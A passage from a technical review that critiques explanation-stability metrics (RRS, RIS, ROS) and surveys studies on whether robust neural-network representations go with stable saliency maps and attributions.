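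RRS is also less useful for comparing explanation methods than it appears. The embeddings do not depend on the method, so for any one perturbed copy, RRS divides every method's change in explanation by the same number. RIS and ROS also use divisors that do not depend on the method, so all three metrics rank the methods identically for that copy. Their overall rankings can differ only because they may take the maximum from different copies and give different inputs more weight when averaging.

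### Near-zero values and maxima

Dividing each feature's change by its original attribution can make a trivial change look large. Suppose the attributions for two features change from (0.5, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.003). The second feature's relative change is 2, so the numerator of all three measures is 2. But the length of the change vector is only 0.4% of the length of the original explanation vector.

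The same thing can happen in the denominator of RRS, where it lowers the score instead. If an embedding moves from (10, 0.001) to (10, 0.003), its relative change is also 2, and the explanation can change a lot without producing a high RRS. If an activation is exactly zero, as often happens after a ReLU, its relative change is undefined. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ does not solve this, because it applies only to the denominator as a whole. Binary input features with the value 0 cause the same problem for RIS.

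A very small denominator causes extreme scores. Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, tested the measures on a network that recognises human actions from the positions of body joints, moving the joints by 2.5 to 80 cm. ROS reached the order of ten million, which they traced to tiny denominators. Their version of ROS divides by the relative change in the predicted probability, and that probability barely changed even under large perturbations. The extreme scores therefore reflect very stable predictions at least as much as unstable explanations.

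Taking the maximum gives such cases more influence. Suppose nine perturbed copies each change the explanation and the embedding by 0.2, giving a ratio of 1. A tenth copy changes the explanation by only 0.1 but the embedding by 0.001, giving a ratio of 100. The final score is then 100, even though it comes from the copy that changed the explanation least.

The maximum over a random sample also tends to rise as the sample grows, so scores based on 50 copies are not directly comparable with scores based on 200. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, uses 200 copies and an $\epsilon_{\min}$ of 0.000001 by default. If a perturbation leaves the embedding unchanged but changes the explanation by 0.2, the score is 200,000, which is so large only because $\epsilon_{\min}$ is so small. *T-Explainer* (2024) adds versions of RIS and ROS based on the mean change, which are less sensitive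 to a single copy.

### Results from later toolkits

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) changed the definitions in *OpenXAI*, a toolkit for comparing explanation methods on tabular data. A revised version of the paper divides the length of each change by the length of the original vector, as in the derivation above, so one near-zero feature no longer dominates. It also uses much smaller noise, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. The neural networks have two hidden layers, and RRS uses the output of the first.

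These are the results for the neural network trained on COMPAS, on a logarithmic scale:

| Method | RIS | RRS | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.59 | 2.83 | 3.86 |
| Plain gradient | 4.68 | 3.96 | 4.30 |
| Gradient times input | 4.99 | 4.30 | 5.46 |
| SHAP | 10.55 | 10.39 | 12.80 |
| Random attributions | 13.11 | 12.88 | 15.30 |
| LIME | 15.23 | 15.13 | 16.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 17.33 | 17.21 | 18.09 |

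All three measures rank the methods in the same order here, so measuring the hidden layer did not change the comparison. Integrated Gradients had the best RRS for the neural networks on all eight datasets. SmoothGrad, the best method in the earlier experiment, was worse than random attributions on four of them. (The paper's main text still reports a 63.2% advantage in RRS for SmoothGrad across the real-world datasets, which these tables contradict.)

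Random sampling may explain part of SmoothGrad's decline. SmoothGrad's attributions, like LIME's, vary from run to run if it draws new random samples each time. Dividing this variation by a perturbation of about 0.00001 produces a very large ratio. *T-Explainer* proposes a separate measure, Run Explanation Stability, which compares repeated explanations of an unperturbed input and could show how large this effect is.

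Sampling alone is unlikely to explain the most extreme result. On *OpenXAI*'s synthetic data, SmoothGrad had an RRS of 30.62, compared with 10.80 for random attributions. If these are natural logarithms, SmoothGrad's average ratio was about 400 million times as high. The standard error was 1.00 on the logarithmic scale, as one would expect if a single test point accounted for almost the entire average. SmoothGrad's original attributions for that point may all have been close to zero, in which case even the revised definition divides by a very small number.

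It is also unclear what a good score would be. In its main-text tables, *OpenXAI* treats values closest to zero as best. For logistic regression on German Credit, it highlights SHAP's RIS of −0.230 over SmoothGrad's −4.780. A ratio of lengths cannot be negative, so these values must be logarithms, and a value of zero means a ratio of one. By this standard, the best explanation changes by the same percentage as the input. The appendix instead treats the lowest value as best, which favours an explanation that does not change at all. *T-Explainer* describes its stability scores as unitless, with no ideal value.

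For deep networks, RRS also depends on which layers are included. A Quantus tutorial computes it for Integrated Gradients on eight photographs, using EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network. The average was about 30 with all layers included, 1,682 for three early layers and 77,205 for the last convolutional layer. When each activation's relative change counts separately, adding activations can only increase the denominator, which explains part of this gap. The tutorial used only five perturbed copies per image, and the software warned that its noise settings had not changed the input. The exact values therefore mean little, but the largest is more than a thousand times the smallest, so an RRS score can't be interpreted without knowing which layers were used.

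The meaning of "representation" varies between studies. Pellano and colleagues computed RRS from the same pre-softmax output scores that Agarwal and colleagues had used for ROS. Pellano's group found that Grad-CAM and a closely related method were consistently more stable than random attributions, but this comparison is a weak test because random attributions change completely with every draw.

### Proportion is not correlation

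Even a perfectly computed RRS would not test whether stable explanations accompany robust representations. Suppose two networks both have a relative explanation change of 0.2, but their embeddings change by 0.1 and 0.4, giving RRS scores of 2 and 0.5. The second network gets the better (lower) score even though its representation is less robust and its explanations are no more stable. Two networks can also have the same RRS when one is far more stable in both respects. Changes of 0.01 in the explanation and 0.005 in the embedding give a ratio of 2, and so do changes of 0.8 and 0.4.

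Nor does the level of RRS reveal whether the two changes rise and fall together, as these two sets of three networks illustrate:

| Embedding changes | Explanation changes | RRS | Correlation between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 10, 10, 10 | Perfect |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | None (explanation change is constant) |

The networks in the top row have poor RRS scores even though their explanation changes are exactly proportional to their embedding changes. In the bottom row, how far an embedding moved does not help predict how much the explanation changed, yet these networks have good scores.

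Correlating RRS with embedding shift would not help either. The shift is in the denominator of RRS, so the two tend to be negatively correlated even if explanations and embeddings change independently.

For each perturbed copy in the test, the relative change in the explanation is at most RRS times the relative change in the embedding, as long as that change in the embedding is above $\epsilon_{\min}$. If RRS were roughly the same across networks, those with more robust embeddings would therefore have a smaller upper bound on how much their explanations could change. Testing whether their explanations actually change less requires measuring the two changes separately.

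## Do networks with more robust representations give more stable explanations?

Rajput's 2026 preprint measures embedding shift and changes in saliency maps separately, in networks with the same design but different training. On chest X-rays, the training that reduced embedding shift also made the saliency maps more stable. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis across networks, but it comes from only a few networks, and several other factors could explain the result.

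### Penalising movement in the embedding

Ordinary training rewards correct predictions but does not directly keep embeddings stable. Rajput shows why this matters using a linear model. Suppose the label is $s + \rho n$ plus random error, where $s$ is a relevant feature and $n$ is a nuisance, such as a scanner artefact that happened to accompany the disease in the training data. The best predictor then has slope $\rho$ along $n$. If the readout stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, the encoder's slope along $n$ must be at least $\rho/L$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ therefore shifts the embedding by an average squared distance of at least $\sigma^2\rho^2/L^2$, and more training data does not reduce this minimum. The proof covers only the linear model with Gaussian features, not deep networks.

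Rajput's remedy is to make a noisy copy $x + \delta$ of each training image and minimise

$$\ell(x) + \ell(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\|h(x) - h(x+\delta)\|^2$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\delta$ is Gaussian noise. The last term penalises movement in the embedding. For faint noise, it is roughly a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian, by the approximation in an earlier section. A network could bring this term to zero by giving every image the same embedding, but then it could not classify anything. The algorithm also limits the penalty to 30% of the classification loss.

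The penalty applies at two or three intermediate layers, after each embedding is scaled to length 1, so it falls as cosine similarity rises and does not depend on the embeddings' original lengths.

### The chest X-ray result

Rajput trained four versions of ResNet-50 to classify chest X-rays: the ordinary version, the version with the penalty, one trained on clean and noisy images without the penalty, and one trained with virtual adversarial training. Virtual adversarial training penalises changes in the network's output under the small perturbation that changes it most.

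Last-stage drift is the Euclidean distance between the feature maps of a clean and a noisy image after the last of ResNet's four stages. The saliency cosine compares the gradient-based saliency maps of the two images.

| Training | Last-stage drift | Saliency cosine | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.68 | 0.530 | 85.9% | 62.5% |
| Virtual adversarial | 11.89 | below 0.718 | 86.9% | 78.1% |
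| Clean and noisy images | about 3.3 | below 0.718 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Clean and noisy images, with penalty | 3.34 | 0.718 | 91.3% | 90.7% |

The penalised version reduced drift by 74% compared with ordinary training, but the maps improved much less. If the two maps have the same length, the increase in cosine from 0.530 to 0.718 corresponds to a drop in relative change from 97% to 75%, so noise still changed the maps a lot even in the most stable network.

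Training on noisy images alone reduced the drift by about as much as training with the penalty, so the penalty was not responsible for the reduction. Yet the penalised network had the most stable maps. If its maps were much more stable than those of the network trained on noisy images alone, the penalty stabilised them without further reducing last-stage drift. Rajput gives exact saliency figures only for the ordinary and penalised networks, so the size of this difference is unclear.

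Changed predictions could explain most of the gap in map stability between the ordinary network (0.530) and the penalised one (0.718). Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by 23.4 percentage points, so at least that share of its predictions changed from right to wrong. In describing the saliency test, Rajput does not mention excluding images whose predictions changed, or specify the noise level. If the test used this level and the maps for those images had an average cosine of zero, the remaining images would need to average only 0.69 to produce the overall 0.530. The penalised network's accuracy fell by just 0.6 points, so excluding changed predictions would hardly affect its score.

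Drift also depends on the scale of the activations, which the penalty does not control. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Rajput found that the final layer's maximum stretch was about 1.40 with and without the penalty, so the penalised network is unlikely to have merely shrunk its embeddings and enlarged the weights after them. He does not report this check for the X-ray networks.

The test also used the same kind of noise as training. The penalised network classified X-rays more accurately after blurring, rotation and zooming too, but the drift and saliency results cover only noise. Even with Gaussian noise, the benefit can depend on the noise level. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced drift from 0.692 to 0.385 at a noise level of 0.10. At 0.20, drift was 0.929 with ordinary training and 0.935 with the penalty, which contradicts the paper's caption that the penalised network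 had the lowest drift at every level.

The X-ray results come from one author and one training run per method, so they do not show how much either measure varies between runs. The paper reports no correlation coefficient. It gives exact figures for both measures for only two networks, and a coefficient computed from these would be meaningless because any two points lie on a straight line.

### Which network is more robust?

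Comparing networks also requires a measure of representation robustness, and different measures can favour different networks. In Rajput's results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training lowered the network's Jacobian norm but worsened its Trajectory Deviation Index, which compares distances within classes to distances between them. The full comparison covers five training methods and also includes the index for noisy images. The last column shows how much of its accuracy a linear classifier keeps under noise when it uses only the last layer's embeddings.

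| Training | Jacobian norm (lower is better) | Index, clean (lower is better) | Index, noise of 0.20 (lower is better) | Accuracy kept, noise of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 | 2.468 | 76.8% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.01 | 1.276 | 2.037 | 85.8% |
| Clean and noisy images | 13.09 | 1.074 | 1.646 | 93.7% |
| Clean and noisy images, with penalty | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.305 | 91.6% |
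| Adversarial | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.892 | 94.8% |

The adversarially trained network is the best of the five by Jacobian norm and the worst by the clean index. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.6 across all five. If one measure predicted explanation stability across these networks, the other would probably predict it in the wrong direction.

The clean index does not measure how far embeddings move, though. Noise of 0.20 more than doubled the ordinary network's index but raised the adversarially trained network's by only 40%, so the adversarially trained network then had the better index. The Jacobian norm is therefore more relevant for testing the hypothesis, even though it depends on the scale of the embeddings. Rajput did not compare saliency maps on CIFAR-10, so his results do not show which measure is associated with stable explanations.

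*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothed feature maps on CIFAR-10, Imagenette and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. It adds noise to the images, keeps only the noisy copies whose predictions stayed the same, and compares the saliency maps by SSIM. Ordinarily trained networks consistently had the least stable maps.

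This result and the low Jacobian norm of Rajput's adversarially trained network suggest that adversarial training can stabilise both embeddings and maps, though the two results come from different networks.

The SSIM scores may also overstate the improvement. Adversarial training tends to produce sparse saliency maps, in which most values are close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces this, in two-layer networks, to an implicit penalty on the sum of the absolute values, which is known to push small values to zero. When a window is blank in both maps, its means, variances and covariance are zero, so only the constants remain in the SSIM formula and the window scores exactly 1. Sparse maps have more such windows, so they can score well even if their few highlighted pixels have moved.

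### Training for stable attributions

Researchers have also trained networks to have stable attributions. If stable attributions and robust representations promote each other, this training should also make the hidden layers more robust.

An early method comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. It uses Integrated Gradients in an unusual way, to divide the change in the classification loss between an image $x$ and a perturbed copy $x'$ among the pixels. One version of the method minimises

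$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x'} \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\|_1$$

on average over the training images. The norm is the sum of the attributions' absolute values. At each step, the algorithm searches for the small perturbation that makes this sum as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

This objective is closely related to adversarial training. The attributions add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, so if one replaces the norm with a plain sum and sets $\lambda = 1$, the objective becomes

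$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'}\big(\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big) = \max_{x'} \ell(x')$$

which is the objective of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives some control over attributions, but that this control can be weak because positive and negative attributions can cancel. If two pixels have attributions of 5 and −4, their plain sum is only 1, but the sum of their absolute values is 9. For networks with a single layer, they prove that the two objectives are the same. A second version of their method adds the norm to the adversarial loss.

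The method from Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, trains the gradient map to resemble the image itself. If the map stays close to the image for every small perturbation, then two similar images must have similar maps. Writing $g(x)$ for the gradient map, they derive

$$\max_\delta \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le 2\max_\delta \|g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \epsilon$$

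where $\epsilon$ is the largest size of perturbation allowed. In practice, the algorithm increases the cosine similarity between map and image, not their closeness in distance, so the training does not strictly enforce the bound.

Both groups tested their networks with Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, which changes the map but not the prediction. The table shows the percentage of top pixels in the Integrated Gradients map that stayed among the top pixels after the attack, followed by the network's accuracy under a separate attack on its predictions. The results for Chen and colleagues are from the second version of their method. The datasets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), photographs of flowers (Flower) and house numbers (SVHN).

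| Study | Dataset | Top pixels kept: ordinary | Top pixels kept: adversarial | Top pixels kept: attribution training | Accuracy under attack: adversarial | Accuracy under attack: attribution training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MNIST | 46.6 | 62.6 | 72.5 | 92.5 | 88.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 39.0 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | GTSRB | 54.2 | 68.9 | 74.0 | 83.2 | 77.1 |
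| Chen and colleagues | Flower | 8.1 | 55.9 | 66.3 | 41.9 | 47.1 |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 40.3 | 69.0 | 92.9 | 44.1 | 37.6 |
| Singh and colleagues | SVHN | 60.4 | 39.7 | 61.4 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Singh and colleagues | GTSRB | 68.7 | 86.1 | 92.0 | 87.5 | 84.7 |
| Singh and colleagues | Flower | 38.2 | 80.8 | 79.8 | 69.9 | 33.1 |

Adversarial training made the maps more stable in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was SVHN, where it raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 50.1%, but the share of top pixels kept fell from 60.4% to 39.7%. Kendall's rank correlation between the maps barely changed (0.565 and 0.556), so the drop may partly reflect how strict the top-pixel measure is. Still, a network's predictions can become much more robust without its maps becoming more stable.

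Attribution training also gave more stable maps than adversarial training in seven of eight comparisons, but its predictions were less robust in seven of eight. The networks with the most stable maps therefore usually did not have the most robust predictions.

The choice of network and training recipe mattered about as much as the choice of method. On Flower, adversarially trained networks kept 55.9% of the top pixels in one study and 80.8% in the other. On both datasets that the studies share, Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had more stable maps than Chen and colleagues' attribution-trained networks.

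Neither study measured whether the hidden representations had become more robust. Chen and colleagues' theory allows attributions to hidden-layer neurons, but their experiments used attributions to pixels.

There is a mathematical reason to expect more stable *outputs*. If an explanation method's attributions $A(x)$ add up to the class score, Singh and colleagues show that

$$|S_c(x) - S_c(x')| \le \|A(x) - A(x')\|_1$$

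because the score cannot change by more than the total change in its parts. The same is true of Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, since the baseline's score cancels. Stable attributions therefore imply a stable score, provided that one compares the attributions themselves and not just their ranks or directions. This argument does not extend to embeddings. If later layers ignore one of the hidden activations, for example, that activation can change by any amount without affecting the score or the attributions.

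### Internal layers in Bayesian networks

Explanations can also describe a hidden layer instead of the final prediction. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) studied such explanations in Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single set of weights. A Bayesian network makes a prediction by averaging the outputs of many networks whose weights are drawn from this distribution.

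Carbone and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation and averaged the maps in the same way as the predictions. They also started the method's backward pass from internal layers to map the pixels that matter most for each layer's activations. They measured stability as the share of the most relevant pixels that stayed the same after an attack on the prediction.

Carbone and colleagues expected averaging over draws of the weights to help because training data determine how the network's output changes between realistic images, but leave its behaviour in other directions largely unconstrained. The gradient in those other directions can therefore differ greatly from one draw to another. They proved that, for an infinitely wide network with unlimited training data, these components of the gradient average to zero, so only the components along the data remain.

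In tests with 500 images per dataset, the Bayesian networks had more stable maps than ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, including at internal layers. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was modest. Carbone and colleagues suggest that the conditions of their proof do not hold for this more complex dataset.

The results for internal layers concern the stability of a layer's explanation, not of its activations, so they are not direct evidence for the hypothesis. A perturbation could leave a layer's activations nearly unchanged while altering which pixels they are most sensitive to, as in the ripple example from an earlier section. The study did not measure embedding shift.

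Averaging may also explain the stability better than any property of the individual networks. The Bayesian maps averaged up to 100 networks, while the ordinary maps came from one. SmoothGrad also stabilises maps by averaging, without changing the network. Comparing the Bayesian maps with averaged maps from an equal number of ordinary networks would help separate the two explanations.

Carbone and colleagues also compared images within each network. They plotted the stability of each image's map against the robustness of its prediction, defined as one minus the largest change in any class probability. In Bayesian networks, the two were strongly and positively correlated, especially with more draws of the weights. In ordinary networks, maps were fragile even for images whose class probabilities hardly changed.

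### Comparisons over many networks

A convincing test would measure both embeddings and explanations in a large set of networks. No study seems to have done this yet, but several from 2026 cover parts of it.

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compares explanations in six language models. It measures each word's importance by removing the word and recording the effect on the prediction, then checks how many of the five most important words stay the same after a perturbation. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.60 to 0.62 for BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoders (models that process a whole text at once). It was higher for four Qwen and Llama models, which are decoders (models that predict a text word by word), and rose slightly with size among them, from 0.849 to 0.894. The decoders are also far larger than the encoders, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so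 the gap between the two groups could come from size, design or training data.

*Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) tests 20 vision architectures and finds no association between the stability of a network's internal features and how well it copes with changes in image scale (correlation −0.003). A sample of 20 cannot rule out a moderate link, since the result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.44 in either direction. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that networks with stable representations are also robust in other ways.

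*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a strong association between stable explanations and robust predictions, but it compares only one new model with a baseline. Both models detect human-readable concepts in an image and then classify the image from those concepts. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the new model was more accurate than the baseline for 13 of 15 types of corruption, and the overlap between its active concepts before and after corruption was 0.3 higher on average. In such models, the explanation is a list of the active units in a hidden layer, so the design itself keeps the explanation the same if that layer's activations stay the same.

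A test on ordinary networks would have to measure changes in the representations and changes in the explanations independently. It would have to use the same images and perturbations for every network, and keep only images whose predictions never change. It would also need several explanation methods, since *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that changing the explanation method can reverse which of two architectures looks more stable. Network size, accuracy and training method would have to vary separately, because each could also affect the explanations.

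## Within one network, do explanations and representations change together?

Studying a single network removes the differences in size, training and design that complicated the comparisons in the previous section. One could perturb many images, measure how far each embedding moves and how much each explanation changes, and correlate the two, but no study seems to have reported this correlation.

A few studies come close to testing this. *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (2024) measures the distance between the saliency map of a reference image and the maps of altered versions. It correlates this distance with the changes in the network's confidence and in the input, but neither of these is a hidden representation. The relative representation stability of Agarwal and colleagues uses the changes in explanation and representation for every perturbed copy, but combines them into a ratio. *Non-identifiability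 of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measures the similarity of both Grad-CAM maps and embeddings, but it compares networks trained from ten random seeds rather than an image and its perturbed copy.

The remaining studies test this only in part. One measures both explanations and representations but reports only averages, and others measure embeddings without testing whether explanations are stable.

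### A self-explaining network for firmware

In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) examined a network that classifies firmware, the software built into devices such as routers. The classes are harmless programs, malware and "hackware", which here means security tools that antivirus software may flag as suspicious. Each input is the first 1,024 bytes of a program, arranged as a 32-by-32 grayscale image.

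A self-explaining network produces its explanation as part of the prediction. One branch turns the hidden representation into eight concept activations $c_k(x)$, which are features the network has learned and which have no names. Another branch produces a relevance weight $\theta_{y,k}(x)$ for each class $y$ and concept $k$. The score for a class is the sum of the products:

$$f_y(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{8}\theta_{y,k}(x)\,c_k(x)$$

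The explanation is the list of the eight products, which add up exactly to the score. Georgiades and colleagues call it a latent explanation because it refers to concepts instead of pixels. They trained the network only on clean files, without the extra training term that can make such explanations more stable.

They then attacked the network's predictions with three standard methods: FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM. At the highest strength, no pixel changed by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions of a file at this strength. The last two columns are for an ordinary convolutional network with the same convolutional layers and almost the same number of parameters.

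| Attack | Accuracy | Concept cosine | Relevance cosine | Explanation cosine | Ordinary network: accuracy | Ordinary network: feature cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.4% | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.973 | 64.8% | 0.990 |
| PGD | 3.1% | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.957 | 46.0% | 0.990 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.1% | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.953 | 44.4% | 0.990 |

The self-explaining network's accuracy was 99.38% without an attack. Under the two strongest attacks, almost every prediction was wrong, but the concepts and explanations still pointed in nearly the same direction as before, as measured by cosine similarity. The ordinary network's features were at least as stable by this measure, so the high cosine similarity is not unique to self-explaining networks.

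Georgiades and colleagues conclude that the attacks mainly disrupt how the network combines its concepts and leave the concepts themselves largely intact. But the combination is a plain sum with no weights of its own, so the scores could change only if the concepts or their relevance weights changed. If the vectors kept their lengths, the cosines under PGD correspond to a change of 21% in the concepts and 13% in the relevance weights. These changes overturned nearly every prediction, so the cosine is a poor measure of the part of the change that affected the decision.

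By contrast, the misclassified blurred images in an earlier section had an average cosine of only about 0.29. A high cosine may therefore be more reassuring under ordinary disturbance than under a deliberate attack.

### One class and one training run

Harmless programs make up 97.9% of the 38,887 files, so a classifier that called every file harmless would be 97.9% accurate. The reported 99.38% is only about 1.5 points higher. The stability averages also mostly reflect harmless files. An overall accuracy of 3.1% means that at most about 3% of the harmless files kept their correct class, so the attacks mostly made harmless programs look suspicious.

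The imbalance also makes the cosines hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated files, which the study does not report. Two random files are both harmless 96% of the time, and they begin with headers in the same standard format, so their concepts may be very similar. If unrelated files had an average concept cosine of 0.95, the baseline-adjusted score under PGD would be only 0.56.

One large contribution may also dominate each explanation. When Georgiades and colleagues removed the most important concept for each file, accuracy on clean files fell to 7.9%, whereas removing the least important one left it at 98.3%, so the concepts do matter to the prediction. But if one product is much larger than the other seven, the cosine between two explanations stays close to 1 even when the smaller products change a lot.

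All the results come from a single random seed. The paper reports how much stability varied between files, but another training run could produce different concepts with a different level of stability.

### Agreement built into the explanation

The latent explanation depends on the concepts because it is calculated from them. If the relevance weights were all equal and never changed, the explanation would be proportional to the concepts and would have the same cosine. When the weights vary, the changes multiply, so if a concept activation rises by 20% and its weight rises by 10%, their product rises by 32%.

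A rough calculation suggests that the explanation's stability under PGD adds little information beyond the stability of its two ingredients, the concepts and the relevance weights. The explanation would change by about 25% if the changes in the two were unrelated, and by 34% if they always reinforced each other. The reported explanation cosine corresponds to a change of 29%, which lies between these values. The calculation assumes that the changes are spread evenly over the concepts.

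At most 3.7% of the files can have kept their predicted class under PGD, so filtering out files whose prediction changed would discard nearly the whole test set. A stable explanation is not reassuring here, because if it still refers to the original class, an analyst would see almost the same concept contributions next to a different verdict.

### Stable concepts, less stable pixel maps

Georgiades and colleagues also turned the explanation into a pixel map, so that they could compare it with ordinary attribution methods. They multiplied each concept's contribution by the gradient of that concept with respect to the pixels:

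$$A(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{8}\theta_{y,k}(x)\,c_k(x)\,\nabla c_k(x)$$

They tested these maps under FGSM only and published the results as charts, without exact values. The projected maps were moderately stable, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were more stable, and Grad-CAM was consistently unstable.

The projected map uses the same contributions that had a cosine of 0.973 in the latent explanation. The pixel map differs from that explanation only through the gradients of the concepts. These gradients form the encoder's Jacobian, which can change a lot even when the concepts barely change.

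Grad-CAM's instability is more surprising, since its maps were the most stable in the Feature Attribution Stability Suite. In this network, several layers separate the convolutional feature maps from the class scores, so the weights Grad-CAM gives the feature maps can vary with the input. FGSM at full strength also changed about 90% of the predictions, so Grad-CAM's maps ought to have changed if it explained the newly predicted class each time.

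The instability of the Grad-CAM maps does not refute the hypothesis within a network, because maps that are unstable on average could still change most for the files whose concepts moved most. Georgiades and colleagues averaged each measure over the test set, so their results cannot show whether the maps changed in this way.

### Answers that hold while embeddings move

Cases where an embedding shifts a lot but the prediction stays the same would be useful for testing whether explanations follow embeddings. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their main results are for Qwen3-VL-2B, which has about two billion parameters, on roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark.

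The embedding here is the final layer's activation vector at the last position before the answer. The table shows how often each perturbation changed the chosen answer and the average cosine similarity between the original and perturbed embeddings under two kinds of prompt.

| Perturbation | Changed answers | Cosine, open-ended prompt | Cosine, multiple-choice prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 6.2% | 0.989 | 0.995 |
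| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Rescaling | 7.9% | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| Rescaling with padding | 8.0% | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 0.963 | 0.976 |
| Overlaid text | 19.2% | 0.866 | 0.918 |

The overlaid text was a phrase such as "Answer is B" and always named an option the model had not chosen. The model kept its answer in about 81% of these trials, even though the average cosine similarity fell to 0.866. Wani and colleagues conclude that a stable answer can hide a considerable change in the representation.

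The conclusion is plausible, but 0.866 is the average over all trials, including those with changed answers. If the trials with changed answers had an average cosine of 0.5, the others would have to average 0.95, which is a much smaller movement. The 0.866 figure also comes from the open-ended prompt, whereas the changed answers come from multiple-choice scoring, so the multiple-choice prompt's cosine of 0.918 is a closer match.

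Some of the movement is also appropriate, because a model that reads words in an image should represent them somewhere, even if they don't affect its answer. Random text of the same size changed only 6.4% of answers, and an empty box 4.3%, so most of the changes depended on what the text said.

Wani and colleagues provide a baseline from unrelated images, using embeddings of the model's freely worded answers. Overlaid text moved these embeddings, on average, 78% of the typical distance between those for unrelated images, while the other perturbations moved them 4% to 9% of that distance. In Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family, the figure for overlaid text was about 18%. These embeddings are averages over the words of the answer, so a differently worded answer shifts them even if the model processes the image in the same way.

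The study did not compute any explanations, but it gives a reason to expect that embeddings move by different amounts even among pairs whose predictions stay the same. A test of the hypothesis would need this variation.

### The same output from other activations

A similar separation appears in the insertion test, the faithfulness check described earlier that reveals an image's highest-ranked pixels step by step. A network may recover its original prediction from those pixels alone, and Zhang and McMillan (2025) asked in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* whether it does so through the same hidden activations.

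One attribution method directly optimises the insertion score, which is the average probability of the original class as pixels are added in order of importance. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM. But its partial images produced activations less similar to those of the full image. At the last block of layers, the average cosine between the two was 0.592, compared with 0.654 to 0.708 for four established methods. The gap was larger on VGG-16, where the average was 0.344 for this method and 0.561 to 0.640 for the others.

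A low cosine does not prove that the network used a different computation. Integrated Gradients had even lower cosines, at 0.485 and 0.260, but the pixels it selected did not preserve the prediction. Zhang and McMillan therefore identified the feature channels on which the prediction for each full image depended and switched them off during the insertion test. On ResNet-50, the optimised method kept 82% of its insertion score, while the established methods kept 38% to 46%. The optimised maps evidently highlighted pixels that produce the same output through other channels, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

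They reduced the rerouting by blocking every optimisation step that would move a hidden activation further from its value for the full image. In the strictest version for ResNet-50, the cosine rose to 0.758 and the share of the score that remained after the intervention fell to 42%. The insertion score fell to 0.590, still slightly above Grad-CAM's. The maps also showed coherent areas instead of scattered fragments.

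Tying the method to the original activations therefore changed the explanations considerably. But a coherent map may still be unstable, and hiding most of an image is more than a slight perturbation. The insertion test measures how faithful a map is, but doesn't compare it with the map for a perturbed copy of the image.

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, interpret such rerouting favourably. They argue that networks are robust partly because they have several internal routes to the same answer and can switch when a perturbation disrupts one. A large embedding shift with an unchanged prediction would then indicate useful redundancy, and a matching change in the explanation would not be a fault. Their argument is conceptual and does not establish how often networks switch routes under slight perturbations.

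### Embedding shift and diagnostic error

In medicine, the hope is that an unusually large embedding shift could warn of an unreliable result. *Embedded Shift Evolution in Explainable Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a book chapter on medical imaging, relates embedding shifts to diagnostic error for breast cancer and a form of leukaemia. It applies blur and two edge filters, Canny and Sobel, which reduce an image to outlines of its shapes.

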